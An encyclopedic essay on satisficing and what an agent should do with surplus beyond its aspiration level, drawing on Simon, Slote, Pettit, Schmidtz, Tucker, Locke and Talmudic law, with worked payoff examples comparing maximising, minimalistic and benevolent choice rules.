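# What agents should do with surplus once their own aspiration level is met

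## Aspiration levels and what is left over

An agent that satisfices looks through its options until it finds one that meets a set standard, and then stops looking. The word blends "satisfy" and "suffice". Satisficing is usually contrasted with maximising, in which the agent compares all its options and takes the best. The satisficer's standard is its aspiration level, the lowest payoff it counts as good enough. Often several options meet that level, and some leave far more for other people than the rest do, so aiming only to get enough doesn't determine which of them the agent chooses.

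The idea comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon, whose *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticized the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows his options, ranks every outcome and calculates which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed replacing the full scale of payoffs with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and put the boundary between them at the aspiration level. Psychologists already used that term. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace it to Dembo, who wrote of an *Anspruchsniveau* in 1931, and to Lewin, who used the English phrase in 1935. Simon introduced the verb "satisfice" later, in a companion paper of 1956.

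### Simon's stopping rule

In Simon's procedure, the agent first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, and then for an action whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. It takes the first such action it finds. Simon compared this with linear programming, the mathematics of planning under limits, where testing whether a plan is feasible means checking that it satisfies a list of inequalities, while finding the optimal plan means searching the feasible ones for the best. A satisficer adds one more inequality to the list, requiring its own payoff to meet its aspiration level.

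Simon's main example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon himself raised the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 may both be very satisfactory, but a rational seller would still prefer $25,000. He gave two replies. First, the offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. Second, the two-valued scale of satisfactory and unsatisfactory may be a fair approximation to a finer one on which each further dollar matters much less than the one before.

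In both replies, the seller would still prefer more money. In the first, he would be glad of $25,000 but does not have that offer when he accepts $16,000. In the second, the extra $9,000 is worth little to him, but more than nothing. Artinger and colleagues report that Simon later thought "best so far" summarized satisficing better than "good enough", and "best so far" fits the sequential case well. A person who stops for reasons like these, or because searching further would take too much time, effort or money, is not giving anything up for someone else's sake by stopping.

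Simon also saw that his procedure might turn up several satisfactory options, or none. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024), a commentary on his article, notes that the procedure guarantees neither the existence nor the uniqueness of a solution. When there are several satisfactory options, Simon said, the agent takes the first one it examines. This rule identifies a single choice in the house example, where the buyers fix the order, but not for a chess player with several forced mates on the board, because Simon conceded that no theory predicts which mate the player will find first.

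His second remedy was to let the aspiration level move, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. Over a series of choices, this tends to reduce the number of satisfactory options towards one. It does so by raising what the agent demands, which also shrinks the surplus (whatever is available beyond what the agent needs to reach its aspiration level) without giving any of it to anyone else.

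Simon's scheme can take other people into account. He allowed the payoff to be a list of numbers instead of a single one, and in a group decision each number can be one member's payoff. An option is then satisfactory if every member gets at least some minimum. This protects the others up to that minimum, but it doesn't settle which option to choose, since several may meet every member's minimum.

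### Four rules for choosing

Let x be an option, u(x) the agent's own payoff from it, and a the aspiration level. The acceptable set A = {x : u(x) ≥ a} contains every available option that reaches the aspiration level. The literature has no settled names for the ways of choosing within this set. Giarlotta and Petralia note that the meaning of "satisficing" itself depends so much on context that the term's testable implications may be unclear. The four names below are for convenience, and each keeps one meaning throughout.

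- Maximising rule: choose the option with the highest u(x). The aspiration level plays no part.
- Bare satisficing rule: choose any option in A, with no further criterion.
- Minimalistic rule: minimise n(x) subject to u(x) ≥ a, where n(x) measures the resources the option uses, the effort it takes or the side effects it has.
- Benevolent rule: maximise v(x) subject to u(x) ≥ a, where v(x) is the payoff to the other agent.

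The formula for the minimalistic rule originated in an informal forum discussion. *Defining a limited satisficer*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who considers the notion of a satisficer underdefined, says that many people picture an agent that makes the least effort needed to reach its goal and disturbs the world no more than it must. A commenter, Vaniver, made this more exact by describing a satisficer as having a desirability function, a threshold and a sequence in which it considers possible solutions. It stops at the first solution that reaches the threshold, and it is "well-behaved" if the sequence runs from low n to high n. To keep a room properly lit, a well-behaved satisficer would consider adjusting the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the sun.

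Vaniver's construction also answers the question Simon left open about the chess player. The order of search determines which acceptable option the agent takes, so whoever fixes the order has in effect chosen a rule. If the options come up in order of n, the bare satisficing rule and the minimalistic rule give the same result.

A small example shows how far apart the rules can be. An agent has six options, written as (own payoff, other's payoff):

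(10,0), (7,3), (6,8), (4,6), (4,0), (3,9).

Its aspiration level is 4, so every option except (3,9) is acceptable.

A maximiser takes (10,0) and the other agent gets nothing. A bare satisficer may take any of the first five options. If all five are equally likely, the other agent gets 3.4 on average, but equal likelihood is an extra assumption. Without it, the bare rule allows the other agent to get anything from 0 to 8, and the satisficer may choose the same option as the maximiser. On the same assumption, the satisficer's own payoff averages 6.2, which is 3.8 less than it would get from (10,0), so it gives up more than the other agent gains.

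For the minimalistic rule, suppose that n is the agent's own take. The rule then does not choose between (4,6) and (4,0), because the agent takes 4 in both, even though the other agent gets 6 in the first and nothing in the second. The benevolent rule selects (6,8). It does not select (3,9), which is better for the other agent, because 3 is below the agent's own aspiration level.

So an agent that takes the least for itself does not necessarily do the most for others. In (6,8) the agent takes 2 more than it needs, and the other agent gets 2 more than in (4,6), the better of the two minimalistic outcomes. Both agents are better off in (6,8), so (4,6) is not Pareto efficient: somebody could gain without anybody losing. This is even clearer for (4,0), where the other agent gets nothing.

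How much the rules differ depends on both the aspiration level and the options. The table gives the result for each range of aspiration levels, where n is again what the agent takes for itself.

| Aspiration level | Acceptable options | Bare rule: other's average | Minimalistic rule | Benevolent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 3 | all six | 4.3 | (3,9) | (3,9) |
| above 3, up to 4 | all except (3,9) | 3.4 | (4,6) or (4,0) | (6,8) |
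| above 4, up to 6 | (10,0), (7,3), (6,8) | 3.7 | (6,8) | (6,8) |
| above 6, up to 7 | (10,0), (7,3) | 1.5 | (7,3) | (7,3) |
| above 7, up to 10 | (10,0) | 0 | (10,0) | (10,0) |

The minimalistic and benevolent rules choose different outcomes in only one row. In (10,0), (7,3) and (4,6) the payoffs add up to 10, as if the agents were dividing a fixed stock. Every unit the agent declines then goes to the other, so taking the least also does the most for the other. The two can differ when the total varies. The total is only 4 at (4,0) but 14 at (6,8), and the agent can help bring about the larger total only by accepting 6 for itself. If aspirations rise far enough in the way Simon describes, they lead to the bottom row, where a satisficer whose standard exceeds 7 behaves exactly like a maximiser in this example.

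The minimalistic rule's outcome also depends on what n measures. If n were the total of both payoffs, as it might be for an agent trying to draw as little as possible from a common store, the rule would select (4,0), the worst acceptable outcome for the other agent. If n counted only the harm of leaving the other agent short, minimising it would amount to following the benevolent rule. To keep the two rules distinct, n has to measure what the agent takes, uses or disturbs, and not how well others fare. Effort is a poor substitute for harm. Another commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* pointed out that the proposal tacitly assumes that interfering with the outside world takes effort, but some very harmful actions are easy.

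Whether the inequality is strict also affects which option the rule selects. Vaniver's minimisation formula required the payoff to exceed the threshold, but his stopping rule only required the payoff to equal it or more. In the example, the strict version excludes both (4,6) and (4,0), so the minimalistic rule selects (6,8). The weak version, u(x) ≥ a, fits the ordinary meaning of an aspiration level, since an agent that aspires to 4 and gets 4 has what it wanted.

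The benevolent rule has its own gap when there is more than one other agent. Suppose one acceptable option gives two others 9 and 0, and another gives them 4 and 4. The first has the larger total, but the second is better for the worse-off agent, so "best for the others" needs a further principle to choose between them. The benevolent rule also requires the agent to know what its options are worth to others, which the minimalistic rule does not, at least when n is the agent's own payoff.

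### Why "surplus utility" is a loose phrase

Strictly speaking, it makes little sense to say that a satisficer has utility to spare. In decision theory, a utility function represents an agent's preferences, all things considered, so "x has more utility than y" means that the agent prefers x to y. If the function already counts everything the agent cares about, including its money, its leisure and its neighbours, then the agent cannot be indifferent between a utility of 4 and a utility of 10. If it were indifferent, somebody must have assigned the numbers wrongly.

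One way out is to let the aspiration level concern something narrower than utility, such as income, profit or litres of water. An agent can want 4 units of water, have no use for a fifth, and still care a great deal about what happens to the rest. Its utility then includes other things besides the water. The benevolent rule fits this description easily. In the example, an agent that maximises

min(u, 4) + 0.1 v

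counts its own payoff only up to 4 and adds a small weight for the other agent's. The six options score 4, 4.3, 4.8, 4.6, 4 and 3.9, in the order listed, so the agent picks (6,8). Any positive weight below 1 gives the same choice. At exactly 1 the agent is indifferent between (6,8) and (3,9), and above 1 it sacrifices its own aspiration for the other's sake. A benevolent satisficer with respect to its own payoff can thus be a perfectly ordinary maximiser with respect to everything it values.

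The other way out is to cap the utility function so that it stops rising at the aspiration level. An agent with capped utility is indifferent among all higher outcomes. Once it reaches the cap it is satiated, meaning that giving it more cannot raise its payoff. This is a stronger claim than the first, because it implies that more would be worth nothing to the agent, whereas Simon's house seller would have been pleased with a larger cheque.

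Capping utility is different from setting a threshold on expected utility. The forum question *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?* gives a formula for each. For a utility U between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 1/2, a capped agent maximises E[min(U, 1/2)], where E is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. It cuts off each outcome at the cap and then averages. An agent with a threshold on expected utility uses min(E[U], 1/2), so it averages first and is satisfied if the average is at least 1/2. When every option has a certain outcome, as in the six-option example, the two formulas give the same value. Under risk, they can lead to opposite treatment of other people.

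Suppose an agent again has an aspiration level of 4 and must choose between two risky options. The first gives it 5 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, and leaves the other agent 6. The second gives it 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise 0, and leaves the other agent nothing. The agent's expected payoffs are 4.5 and 9.5, so both options meet a threshold of 4 on the expected payoff, and a benevolent agent is free to take the first. If payoffs are instead capped at 4 before taking the expectation, the values are 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. The capped agent strictly prefers the second option because it is slightly more likely to get its 4 that way, even though it gains nothing from the surplus itself.

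A threshold on the expectation has the opposite weakness. A one per cent chance of 400 has an expected payoff of exactly 4 and so counts as good enough, although the agent will almost certainly get nothing. Simon (1953), in an early draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* for the RAND Corporation, set out separate rules for such cases. The first requires every possible outcome to reach the threshold, the second requires the expected payoff to reach it, and the third appears to limit the probability of falling short. Both of the risky options discussed earlier fail the first rule and pass the second. Under the third, an agent that tolerates a ten per cent chance of failure may take either, while one that tolerates only five per cent must take the option that leaves the other agent with nothing. The published article of 1955 kept the first rule and dropped the other two.

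None of these criteria determines what an agent should do when several options pass. In reply to the forum question, one commenter suggested that a satisficer whose options all lie far above its threshold should perhaps choose the one with the lowest expected utility. This is the minimalistic rule, with the agent's own expected utility as n. The commenter was not at all sure that this was right, and added that satisficers, unlike expected-utility maximisers, have no standard definition.

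### Keeping, wasting, leaving and giving

An agent that has reached its aspiration level can do four things with the surplus, which the ordinary phrase "not taking more than one needs" does not clearly distinguish. It can keep the surplus, as the maximiser does at (10,0), where it holds 6 more than it needs. It can waste the surplus, as at (4,0), where it holds exactly what it needs and nobody has the rest. It can leave the surplus, declining to take it and doing nothing further. Or it can give the surplus, by acting in a way that benefits the other agent.

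The outcome of leaving the surplus depends on whether the other agent can reach it. If it can, the result is (4,6), and if it cannot, the result is (4,0), although the first agent behaves identically in both cases. The minimalistic rule ranks leaving something the other can use equally with leaving something that goes to waste. A farmer who draws only as much water from a stream as the crops need helps the neighbour downstream if the neighbour has a channel, but not if the water runs past into the sea.

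Giving may require more than restraint. Someone who drives alone to town uses the least petrol by going straight there, but the empty seats benefit nobody. Picking up a neighbour on the way uses a little more, so a driver following the minimalistic rule, with petrol as n, would refuse. A benevolent driver who can still arrive in good time would stop. In other cases, the agent helps most by holding back. If (6,8) were not an option, the benevolent rule would select (4,6), and the agent would do its best for the other by taking no more than 4.

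## Is it rational to take less than the best?

Every rule except the maximising rule lets an agent take less for itself than it could. Simon's reasons for stopping early don't cover all such cases, because his house seller does not yet have the higher offer when he accepts the lower one. Philosophers have argued about a harder case, in which the agent has both options, knows which is better for it and could take either just as easily. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, calls a situation "transparent" when the agent knows exactly what its options are and how they rank. Suppose an agent with an aspiration level of 4 must choose between (10,0) and (4,0) in a transparent situation. If it takes (4,0), it gives up 6 and the other agent still gets nothing. The bare satisficing rule permits this choice, and the minimalistic rule requires it when n is the agent's own take.

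Simon (1959) wrote that a firm with several alternatives at or above its aspiration level will choose the best of those it knows about. The philosopher Michael Slote quoted that remark in his Tanner Lectures at Stanford, *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985), and went further than Simon, arguing that a rational person may turn down a better option for one that is good enough, even when both are available.

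### Slote's case for moderation

Slote had already defended a moral version of the idea in a 1984 symposium paper and a 1985 book. In the lectures, he mostly leaves morality aside and considers what it is rational to do when only one's own good is at stake.

Imagine an office worker in the middle of the afternoon who has had a good lunch. She isn't hungry, but she would enjoy a chocolate bar from the refrigerator of free snacks beside her desk. She doesn't take one, even though she isn't dieting, saving her appetite for dinner or too busy to eat. She just feels no need for a snack. Slote thinks that most people sometimes behave like this and that nothing is irrational about it. The worker differs from an ascetic, who keeps enjoyment to a minimum, because she wants more enjoyment, but only up to a certain point.

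A snack is such a small good that one may doubt whether she gives anything up. Slote therefore turns to fairy tales in which the hero has a single wish and asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. The hero knows that he could ask for more and would be better off with it, but he keeps to his request when the wish-granter asks whether he is sure. Fairy tales often warn about human folly, but they do not usually treat this wish as foolish. Slote does not suppose that the money the hero forgoes will go to anyone else, so the hero is not being generous.

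The hero may have a hidden motive, such as fear of offending the wish-granter or a belief that great wealth would corrupt him, and then he is really seeking what is best for himself. Slote accepts that people often have motives like these but sees no ground for assuming that they always do. He compares the assumption with an old argument against altruism. A man who dies to save others does what he most wants, but it would be absurd to conclude that dying was best for him. Similarly, a person can prefer to stop at a comfortable income even if stopping is not best for her. This comparison seems right, but it depends on distinguishing what an agent wants from what benefits it. Defining an agent's good as whatever it prefers, all things considered, rules out Slote's cases.

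Slote's position on money is more cautious than his examples suggest. In one version of the house sale, the seller has a firm bid that he considers good enough, and his agent advises him to wait for a better one, since the buyer is happy to give him several days to answer. The seller accepts at once, and Slote finds this reasonable. But in a footnote Slote considers a seller who has firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 at the same time, and he denies that a moderate person should turn down the larger one. Holding out for a higher price can look like grubbing for money, he says, but accepting one already on offer does not. The seller also can never be certain that he won't need the extra $10,000, while the hero of the fairy tale knows that he will never need more than he wishes for. Slote is therefore most confident about cases, rare in real life, in which the agent's needs are permanently secure.

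### The demand for a reason to take less

The philosopher Philip Pettit replied to Slote in the 1984 symposium. As Slote reports the objection, a person who takes moderate wealth has a reason to choose it, since it is good enough. But she has no reason to choose it over great wealth, which is also good enough and is better. Pettit concluded that her choice is irrational.

Slote first answered that a rational choice does not always need a reason for preferring one option to another. A person facing two equally good staircases can take either. If she had to find a reason for preferring one, she would be stuck like Buridan's ass, the donkey in the fable that starves between two identical piles of hay. This answer is weak as it stands, because the two fortunes, unlike the staircases, are not equally good.

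Slote's second answer is that the moderate person does have a reason to prefer moderate wealth, because the other option is much more than she needs. A habitual maximiser would not count this as a reason, but Slote thinks that reasons can depend on a person's concerns and outlook. To show that lack of need can be a reason by itself, he describes someone who is offered one or two free copies of the morning paper. He thinks most people would take one, even if a second would be no trouble to carry and nobody else would go short. Slote argues that if lack of need can settle this choice, it would be strange if it could only break ties and never outweigh a gain in well-being.

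The newspaper example supports a weaker claim than he needs. It may show that not needing something is some reason to decline it. If so, that reason could outweigh a small enough benefit, such as a snack, but it doesn't follow that it could outweigh the difference between moderate and great wealth. The example also changes the terms of the dispute, since a person who declines a second newspaper because she doesn't need it has given the kind of reason Pettit asked for. The minimalistic rule has the same rationale when n is the agent's own take.

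In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) applied the objection directly to choices among acceptable options. Suppose a seller receives two satisfactory offers at once, $200,000 and $210,000, and prefers the larger. He can't justify taking the smaller by pointing out that it is satisfactory, because the larger is satisfactory too. Whatever makes him prefer the larger offer also gives him a reason to choose it.

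Schmidtz distinguished static choices, in which the options are already known and ranked, from dynamic ones, in which the agent has to search for them. He also distinguished a local optimum, in which one part of life goes as well as possible, from a global optimum, in which life as a whole does. He did not conclude that people should always look for the best. Someone who looks for the best possible house may have too little time and energy left for her children, her health or her career. She may do better overall if she decides what would be satisfactory and takes the first house that meets that standard.

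Even the moment at which a person stops searching need not be the best one. Schmidtz gives the example of a shopper choosing toothpaste, who could look for the exact point at which comparing more brands stops being worthwhile, but finding that point might take more effort than it saves. In Schmidtz's account, such limits on search and calculation explain why she may reasonably not know about a better toothpaste, but not why she should put it back on the shelf when she is holding both tubes and likes it more. The section on computation covers whether these limits force agents to satisfice.

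On this view, a satisficer uses what she saves by stopping early for her own other ends. Other people benefit if they are among those ends, as the house buyer's children are, but the argument does not require this. Schmidtz also separated satisficing from moderation. A person who will be content only as a millionaire by thirty is a satisficer with an immoderate standard, while someone with few wants may pursue them in the best way possible. Schmidtz allowed that a person could choose the more moderate of two satisfactory options because she likes moderation, but her reason would then be that the option is moderate, not that it is satisfactory.

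Sometimes nobody can choose the best option because there isn't one. Schmidtz borrowed an example from John Pollock about an immortal who owns a bottle of wine that improves so fast that waiting another day is always worthwhile. If he waits for the best day, he will never drink it. He could not justify choosing New Year's Eve over the day after, but picking some date is better than picking none. Slote's fairy tale may be a similar case. If there is no largest sum that the hero could ask for, he could always have wished for more, and asking for "enough" is a sensible place to stop. The example would then not show that a person may rationally reject an available best option.

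### Thresholds and their defenders

In *Acting and satisficing*, Sergio Tenenbaum turned these difficulties into a general dilemma by comparing two versions of the permission to satisfice. Under the general version, every choice has a threshold, and the agent may take any option simply because it reaches that threshold. Under the restricted version, the agent has this permission only in some situations, because of their particular features.

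The general version seems much too permissive. It would allow a shopper to choose the worse of two ice creams just because it is good enough, even when the two have the same price and calories and differ in no other way that matters to him. Tenenbaum agrees that a homeowner may accept $150,000 for her house even if she expects to get more by waiting. But if that is rational just because $150,000 is good enough, it should also be rational to accept $150,000 when the same buyer offers her a choice between $150,000 and $160,000, which is obviously irrational.

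The restricted version distinguishes these cases because waiting for another buyer involves anxiety and delay, while choosing the larger of two written offers does not. But a maximiser can explain both cases. The owner wants peace of mind as well as money, and selling early gives her the best combination of the two. A maximiser can also accept that a rough rule is sometimes the best way to decide, or that the owner has no exact rate of exchange between profit and convenience, so several stopping points are equally defensible. Restricting the rule therefore makes it plausible, but also seems to remove what distinguished it from maximising.

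Tenenbaum believes that taking less than the best can be rational when long-term goals are not exactly defined, though this doesn't cover the ice cream example. Suppose Mary wants to run a marathon and also likes singing. At any given moment she would rather sing, and one more second of singing makes no significant difference to her training. But if she always follows that preference, she never trains, and she ends up with a result that she has considered unacceptable all along. To be rational over the whole period, she must be permitted to run at times when she would most like to sing, and she must use that permission often enough. There may be no exact number of training sessions that is best for someone with both goals. In such cases, Tenenbaum argues, maximising is impossible, and she can only follow a rule of doing enough.

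The same structure can arise when people draw on a shared resource. Suppose a household wants to water its garden but also to keep a stream flowing for its neighbours. No single bucket may make a noticeable difference, so if the household decides bucket by bucket, it can drain the stream. Settling on an amount that is enough for the garden would prevent this, even if nobody could say exactly what that amount should be. But the household has a reason for restraint, because it cares about the stream. Tenenbaum's argument supports thresholds where the best total is undefined, but it does not justify an agent's preference for (4,0) over (10,0).

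Patricia Greenspan defended a different kind of threshold in her 2009 article *Resting Content*. In her example, she is on holiday on the Italian Riviera and has the chance to go to Rome. She would be happier in Rome, even with the trouble of getting there, but the Riviera is good enough and she is content to stay. She calls this bird-in-hand satisficing, because she is already enjoying the Riviera and would have to wait to enjoy Rome. Slote's hero, by contrast, has no money yet when he makes his wish. Slote also thought a satisfactory present state could be a reason not to change it. He imagined a hotel guest who declines to swap his newspaper for an identical copy, saying that he is fine with the one he has.

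### Are apparent satisficers really optimisers?

Goh's paper *We Are Optimizers* reinterprets Greenspan's holiday as an optimal choice. Suppose seven days remain, each worth 10 units on the Riviera and 12 in Rome. The journey takes a day, and the trouble of moving subtracts 2 units. Staying is worth 7 × 10 = 70, and moving is worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70. The two plans are equally good, so she gives up nothing by staying.

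This calculation shows how easily an observer could mistake an optimiser for a satisficer, since changing the amount deducted for moving by one unit would change which description applies. It doesn't refute Greenspan. In her example, she would be happier in Rome despite the trouble, and if that judgement already accounts for the lost day and the inconvenience, Goh's figures don't match her example. Lowering the deduction to 1 would restore her case, because Rome would then be worth 71 and it would again be an open question whether she may stay for 70.

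Goh's main example against satisficing removes such complications. A seller called Moe has five firm offers, each 20 per cent higher than the one before. If the lowest is $100,000, the fourth is $172,800 and the fifth $207,360. All five are available at once, and Moe cares only about the price. Goh admits that Schmidtz's principle alone does not refute Moe if he takes the fourth offer. Moe can agree that the fifth is a better price and still deny that a better price is always a better reason, so insisting on the principle assumes what is in dispute. Goh instead appeals to consistency. If Moe rejected the third offer because the fourth was higher, he must accept on the same ground that the fifth is preferable to the fourth.

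Moe can reply that he rejected the third offer because it was not enough, and that a higher price matters to him in a different way once he has enough. Goh thinks that anyone who says this will eventually have to explain what is good about stopping, which might be contentment or the value of a moderate character. If that value makes up for the whole difference in price, the fourth offer is at least as good as the fifth overall, and Moe has optimised. If it makes up for only part of the difference, he still needs a reason to give up the rest.

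Whether this makes Moe an optimiser depends on what is being ranked. The benevolent agent described earlier gets the highest value of everything it cares about by choosing (6,8), but takes 4 less for itself than it could have had. Goh's description is accurate if we rank outcomes by everything the agent cares about, and Slote's if we rank them by what it gets for itself. The other agent receives 8 either way, so what happens to the surplus depends more on what the agent values than on whether we call it an optimiser. Goh's argument does seriously challenge someone like Moe, who has no further value to appeal to and says only that the lower price is enough.

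### Tucker's distinction

Tucker argues that the two sides have often been talking about different kinds of people, both of whom knowingly choose less than the best. One kind aims to get as much of some good as she can, but takes less because another consideration counts against the best option. Tucker calls this motivated submaximisation. For example, a person might want to do as much good as possible but refuse an option that violates somebody's rights. Other familiar grounds for taking less are a special tie to one's family, a conflict between goods that have no common measure, and the absence of any best option, as with Pollock's wine.

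The other person is a satisficer in Tucker's strict sense. She aims to reach a certain level of the good and no higher, and she takes the lesser option because it gets her there. She must value reaching that level purely for its own sake. If she settles for "good enough" only to save time, or because she has learned that contented people live better, she is using it as a means to something else.

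Tucker finds that almost every published defence of satisficing, including Greenspan's, defends the first kind of choice. He reads Slote's later book, *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), the same way, because Slote's moderate person has a standing reason to take more and weighs her lack of need against it. Tucker concludes that no existing argument supports satisficing in the strict sense. He then tries to show that the standard objections to it fail too.

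The objection Tucker examines at greatest length combines two claims. The first, which he accepts, is that a better option always gives the agent some reason to choose it. The second is that an agent with a reason to choose the better option may take the worse one only if something else counts against the better. Tucker distinguishes between justifying a choice, which makes it appropriate, and requiring it, which makes it inappropriate not to choose it. The pain of an operation is a reason that requires avoiding it, since it would be wrong to ignore the pain unless the operation had some benefit. But an agent may disregard a reason that only justifies a choice without needing an excuse. If such reasons exist, the second claim is false.

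Tucker's proposal, Asymmetry, is that the good gives both requiring and justifying reasons. If an option is not good enough, the fact that another is better requires the agent to take the better one, unless something counts against it. Once an option is good enough, that fact only justifies taking the better one. Someone who can have 9,000,001 units of well-being may therefore settle for 9,000,000. Ben Bradley had objected that such a person has no reason to reject the best. Tucker replies that 9,000,000 units are an excellent reason to choose the option that contains them, and that choosing it means rejecting the others. The choice is also consistent with her aims if all she ultimately wants is at least 9,000,000 units, since either option gives her that.

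Asymmetry also answers Goh's charge of inconsistency, because it allows Moe to treat price differences below his threshold as binding and those above it as optional. But Tucker presents it as what a defender of satisficing must believe, and offers no positive argument that it is true. He calls the result a kind of stalemate. The evidence from examples is also mixed. Declining the snack seems sensible, but taking $150,000 when the same buyer has also written down $160,000 seems absurd. Asymmetry also sets no limit on how large an improvement a well-off person may refuse. It is easy to accept when the improvement is one unit in nine million, but much harder when it would double what she has.

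Tucker's argument also defends fewer aspiration levels than it seems to. For this argument, he counts an option as good enough when the agent is well off in it, but an aspiration level can be lower than that. If being well off takes a payoff of 6, Asymmetry does not permit an agent that aspires to 4 to stop there. Similarly, Slote said that rational satisficing requires a reasonable sense of when one has enough.

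### Stopping for someone else's sake

An agent that stops so that others can have the surplus is in a much stronger position than Moe. If it takes (6,8) instead of (10,0), it gives up 4 and the other agent gains 8. That gain counts against (10,0), where the other agent gets nothing, and it is independent of the agent's own payoff. Tucker uses these two features to identify a consideration that can outweigh the best option. The gain is also the kind of reason Pettit asked for, a reason to choose the lesser option over the greater. The choice satisfies Schmidtz too, since the two options differ in what they leave for the other agent. But because the agent has a reason to stop, its choice is not evidence that stopping without a reason is rational.

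To find out why such an agent holds back, one can offer it a choice where holding back doesn't benefit anyone else, such as one between only (10,0) and (4,0). An agent that wanted as much as possible for itself, and held back only for the other's sake, will now take 10. If it still takes 4, it has some other motive, such as Slote's reluctance to take more than one needs, or a satisficer's indifference to which acceptable option it gets. The agent's earlier choice of (6,8) is consistent with all of these motives.

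A reason to take less may not be sufficient, however. Suppose the options are (10,0) and (4,1). The benevolent rule selects (4,1), so the agent gives up 6 so that the other can gain 1. If the agent's utility is capped, it loses nothing by this, and even the slightest concern for the other agent can settle the choice. If the surplus is still worth something to the agent, the trade needs a stronger justification. An agent that maximises u + wv, where u is its own payoff, v is the other's and w is the weight it gives to v, takes (4,1) only if w is above 6. To prefer (6,8) to (10,0), it needs a weight above one half.

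If Asymmetry is true, an agent that already has enough may take more for itself but is never required to. It may then give up 6 units so that someone else can have 1, even if it doesn't believe that the other's one unit is worth more than its own six. If Asymmetry is false, following the benevolent rule is rational only for agents that place no value on their surplus or give enough weight to what others gain. Concern for others therefore explains why an agent should stop at all, but leaves open how much it may rationally give up for how small a gain to others.

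The original dispute continues for agents that have no such concern. Choosing between (10,0) and (4,0) affects nobody else, but choosing (4,6) over (10,0) gives the other agent 6, even if the first agent never thinks about it. If Pettit is right, a rational agent in that position takes the 10 unless it has some reason not to. If Tucker's Asymmetry is right, it may rationally take either, so the other agent still cannot count on getting the 6. Asymmetry concerns what an agent's own good requires of it, and leaves open whether the other's gain of 6 is a reason the agent may ignore or a moral demand on it.

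## What is owed to others when helping costs nothing

The dispute between Pettit and Slote doesn't arise when an agent chooses between (4,6) and (4,0), because its own payoff is 4 either way. The open question is whether it is morally permissible for the agent to choose (4,0), which leaves the other agent with nothing.

### Two old statements of a duty

In section 6 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke wrote that everyone must preserve himself and, "when his own preservation comes not in competition", must also preserve the rest of mankind as much as he can. He based this duty on the belief that people belong to the God who made them. Like the benevolent rule, the duty tells the agent to do its best for others once its own position is secure. But the agent's position counts as secure once its survival is not at stake, and it only has to help others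 survive. A farmer whose life is safe may have to give up a good deal of comfort to keep a neighbour alive, but under this rule he owes nothing to a neighbour who only wants to live more comfortably.

The rest of Locke's sentence mostly forbids harming people, so how much active help he meant to demand is open to debate. He was clearer in section 42 of the *First Treatise*, where he said that a person in pressing need has a right to "the surplusage" of another's goods.

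Under the Talmud, the compilation of rabbinic law and debate, a court may compel people not to act with "the trait of Sodom", which means refusing someone a benefit when, in the usual formula, one person benefits and the other loses nothing. In one case, a man has been living in an empty courtyard without the owner's knowledge. The owner was not trying to let it, and the man would otherwise have rented somewhere else. On the view that prevailed, he owes no rent. Medieval commentators added that the owner could have kept him out from the start, so the rule does not entitle strangers to move into empty houses.

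In another case, several brothers are dividing inherited land, and one who already owns the field next door asks for the adjoining share. Rabbah would compel the others to agree. Rav Yosef answers that they may hold out for a higher price, because that plot is worth more to their brother than to anyone else. The two rabbis disagree about whether giving up a chance to bargain counts as a loss.

The Sodom rule requires the agent to choose (4,6) over (4,0), since it gets 4 either way. Choosing (6,8) over (10,0) would lose the agent 4, so the rule doesn't apply unless the surplus is worth nothing to it, as when its utility is capped. Locke's duty could apply despite that loss, but only if the other agent needed the 8 to stay alive.

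### Good enough as a moral standard

Slote thought that people may stop short of doing the best they can for others, as well as for themselves. *Maximization, Slotean Satisficing, and Theories of Sufficientarian Justice* (Volacu, 2017) recounts Slote's example of a poor family whose car breaks down at night beside a hotel. The manager gives them a free room and a free meal, but not the best vacant room or the best meal available. Slote found this reasonable. But if the better room would have stood empty and cost no more to clean, the manager withheld it from the family with no benefit to the hotel.

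The theory behind Slote's example is satisficing consequentialism. Consequentialists judge an act by how good its results are, counting everyone's good. The maximising version requires the best available results, and critics have long complained that this asks too much of people. The satisficing version requires only results that are good enough. Its threshold applies to the value of the whole outcome, whereas an aspiration level applies to the agent's own payoff.

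Hurka distinguishes two meanings of "good enough" in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*. On the absolute view, an outcome is good enough if it lies above some fixed level of goodness. On the comparative view, it is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. Suppose the fixed level is 10 and the comparative view requires half of the largest possible improvement. If things now stand at 2 and the agent can raise them to 8 at most, the absolute view requires raising them to 8, while the comparative view requires only 5. If things stand at 12 and could rise to 20, the absolute view requires no improvement, while the comparative view requires raising them to 16.

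Hurka rejects the comparative view for goods such as happiness, because it would allow someone who could relieve all of a person's intense pain without giving anything up to relieve only a reasonable percentage of it. He finds the absolute view attractive for happiness, because nobody has a duty to fetch a chocolate bar for someone who is already content. For achievement and knowledge he prefers maximising, since a fixed level would let a Bach or an Einstein stop developing his talents after very little effort.

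The best-known objection to both views comes from Bradley (2006), who argued in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* that every version of the theory lets agents bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose the outcome will be (6,8) unless the agent presses a button that changes it to (6,4). Pressing it gains the agent nothing, the other loses 4, and the total falls from 14 to 10. The absolute view allows this if a total of 10 is good enough, and a comparative view allows it if it tolerates a shortfall of 4. The philosopher Tim Mulgan devised a case in which Mary can stop a runaway trolley carrying ten people by throwing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander so that his body falls in front of it. Saving ten people by killing one may well count as good enough, although the sandbag would have saved all eleven.

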